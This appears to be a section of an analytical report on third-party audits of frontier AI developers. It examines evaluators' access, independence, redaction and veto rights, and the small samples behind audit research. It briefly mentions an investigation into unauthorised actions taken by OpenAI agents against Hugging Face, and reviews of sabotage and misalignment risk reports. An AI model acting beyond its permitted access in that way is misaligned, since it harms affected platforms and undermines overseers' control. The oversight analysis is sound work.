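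Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, does not mention Altman's pledge. If METR finds a worrying pattern in the chosen run, readers of its report will want to know whether it also occurs in other runs. Under these terms, METR may need OpenAI's permission to check.

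Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 and found that only seven specified the resources available to the evaluators, such as their level of access to the model, computing power or time. None stated what would make its findings obsolete. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed 10 experts from companies, non-profits and government, some of whom design evaluations or write reports on them. Two pointed out that developers grant access voluntarily, and several wanted guidance on how long an evaluation should take, because commercial deadlines limit the time available.

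### Skills and independence

Closer access can make auditors less independent. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who also runs a consultancy, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Some of these ties already exist. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR is too closely connected and too thinly staffed to act as a check, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place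 in banks is weak on this last point, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that these ties have not silenced METR, but it does not show how critical a more distant reviewer would have been. The better safeguard is to have someone without such ties repeat part of the work, as the second set of engineers did in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

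Goodfire is less clearly an auditor of OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish some results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work may make models safer, but customers should not treat it as independent assurance.

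Readers can rarely judge these relationships from the reports. Staufer and colleagues found that only three of the 20 reports gave details of how the developer chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about the people who supplied human comparison scores. Their interviewees said the field judges evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their work.

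Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, wants formal standards instead. She says assessors should disclose commercial relationships before they start, and other professionals should review the quality of their work. She would question the objectivity of a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging. In her view, technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test governance and evidence. She thinks an audit needs both, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Chiodo goes further and says an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team.

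Desai's firm would probably gain from minimum qualifications, since they would keep out some cheaper competitors, but her point about skills still holds. An accountant may confirm that staff reviewed every flag without noticing that the classifier does not work in one of the languages in use, and a red-teamer may break a model without checking whether it is the one on sale. Desai also warns that assurance could become too expensive for small developers. AstraZeneca's relatively light audit included no technical tests and still took 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

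### Control over publication

In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Reuters relied on documents and two people familiar with the negotiations. Both companies were still seeking strict editorial restrictions on 5 October, weeks after publicly supporting evaluators' independence. Some proposals would have had company employees monitor the evaluators' work.

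Anthropic replied that evaluators it already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new organisations while it established the relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. It said it removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose any substantial changes.

A week later, Jurkovic and colleagues said that Anthropic had the right to veto their review as well as redact it. They said METR had taken on the work before Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments changed no conclusions. METR's control over the review therefore depended on Anthropic not using these rights.

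The terms have varied from one assessment to the next.

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | The developer's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | More than 1,000 agent logs, during six days on site | Could remove non-public information |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could redact or veto, and did neither |
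| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | May request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The August investigation examined unauthorised actions by OpenAI agents against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Radar Digital reports that the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their text after OpenAI commented on it. They also said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they had marked. Readers have to trust the investigators on the tone because nobody else can compare the drafts.

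Critics disagree about whether any redaction is acceptable. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic withhold security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo says a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. But a complete ban on redaction would be hard to defend, because a full description of how to steal a model's weights would help someone steal them.

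METR has found a partial solution. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could judge whether the redacted parts mattered. METR (2026) also tied a later review to dated versions of Anthropic's report and promised a new review if changes to the public text affected its opinion. By November, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

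In that November assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which is some evidence that the newer terms work.

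A veto is worse than a redaction because readers may never learn of it. If a developer blocked one review in five and the contract barred the evaluator from saying so, readers could not tell from the published reviews that any were missing. Evaluators should at least be free to say that a review took place and that the developer blocked its release.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Auditors would accept part of this rule, because they too look for corroboration of what people tell them. But the rule gives the developer more control over conversation, Chiodo's most valuable source, than over any other source. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

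When Sewandono asked the city of Amsterdam to cooperate on a trial audit of its crowd-monitoring system, the city, like AI companies, wanted some control over which findings appeared. Sewandono stopped after drawing up the audit questions, so that no findings would be subject to outside control.

### What small samples can show

The survey with the most respondents is also the least representative. Foalem and colleagues asked machine-learning practitioners about a logging scheme they had based on a study of public projects. They received 22 responses, a participation rate of 0.8%, which implies they approached roughly 2,750 people. The respondents supported the scheme, but people who answer such a survey probably care more about logging than those who ignore it. Asking for opinions on a finished proposal may also encourage agreement.

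The interview studies are smaller still. Even if all six of Kim and colleagues' experts had agreed on a point, up to 39% of AI assurance experts could still disagree, at 95% confidence, by the formula for a clean sample. For Sewandono's three auditors, the figure is 63%. Both calculations assume random selection, but Kim and colleagues found their experts through professional contacts and referrals, and Sewandono interviewed people at a single firm.

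Small groups of experts are better at revealing that a problem exists than at showing how common it is. If 30% of companies lacked an inventory of their AI systems, and each of six experts knew one randomly chosen company well, there would be an 88% chance that at least one expert had seen the problem. Estimating the share of companies with the problem to within five percentage points would take a random sample of about 320 companies. The AstraZeneca study is therefore good evidence that a missing inventory can undermine an audit, but it cannot show how often this happens.

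Most of the interviews also concern ordinary companies and public bodies rather than frontier developers. One of Kim and colleagues' experts thought their framework was less suited to general-purpose AI. What the public knows about outsiders' findings at the leading developers comes largely from METR, which conducted or took part in most of the assessments described here. If METR consistently overlooks some kind of failure, its reviews will be consistent with one another but wrong.
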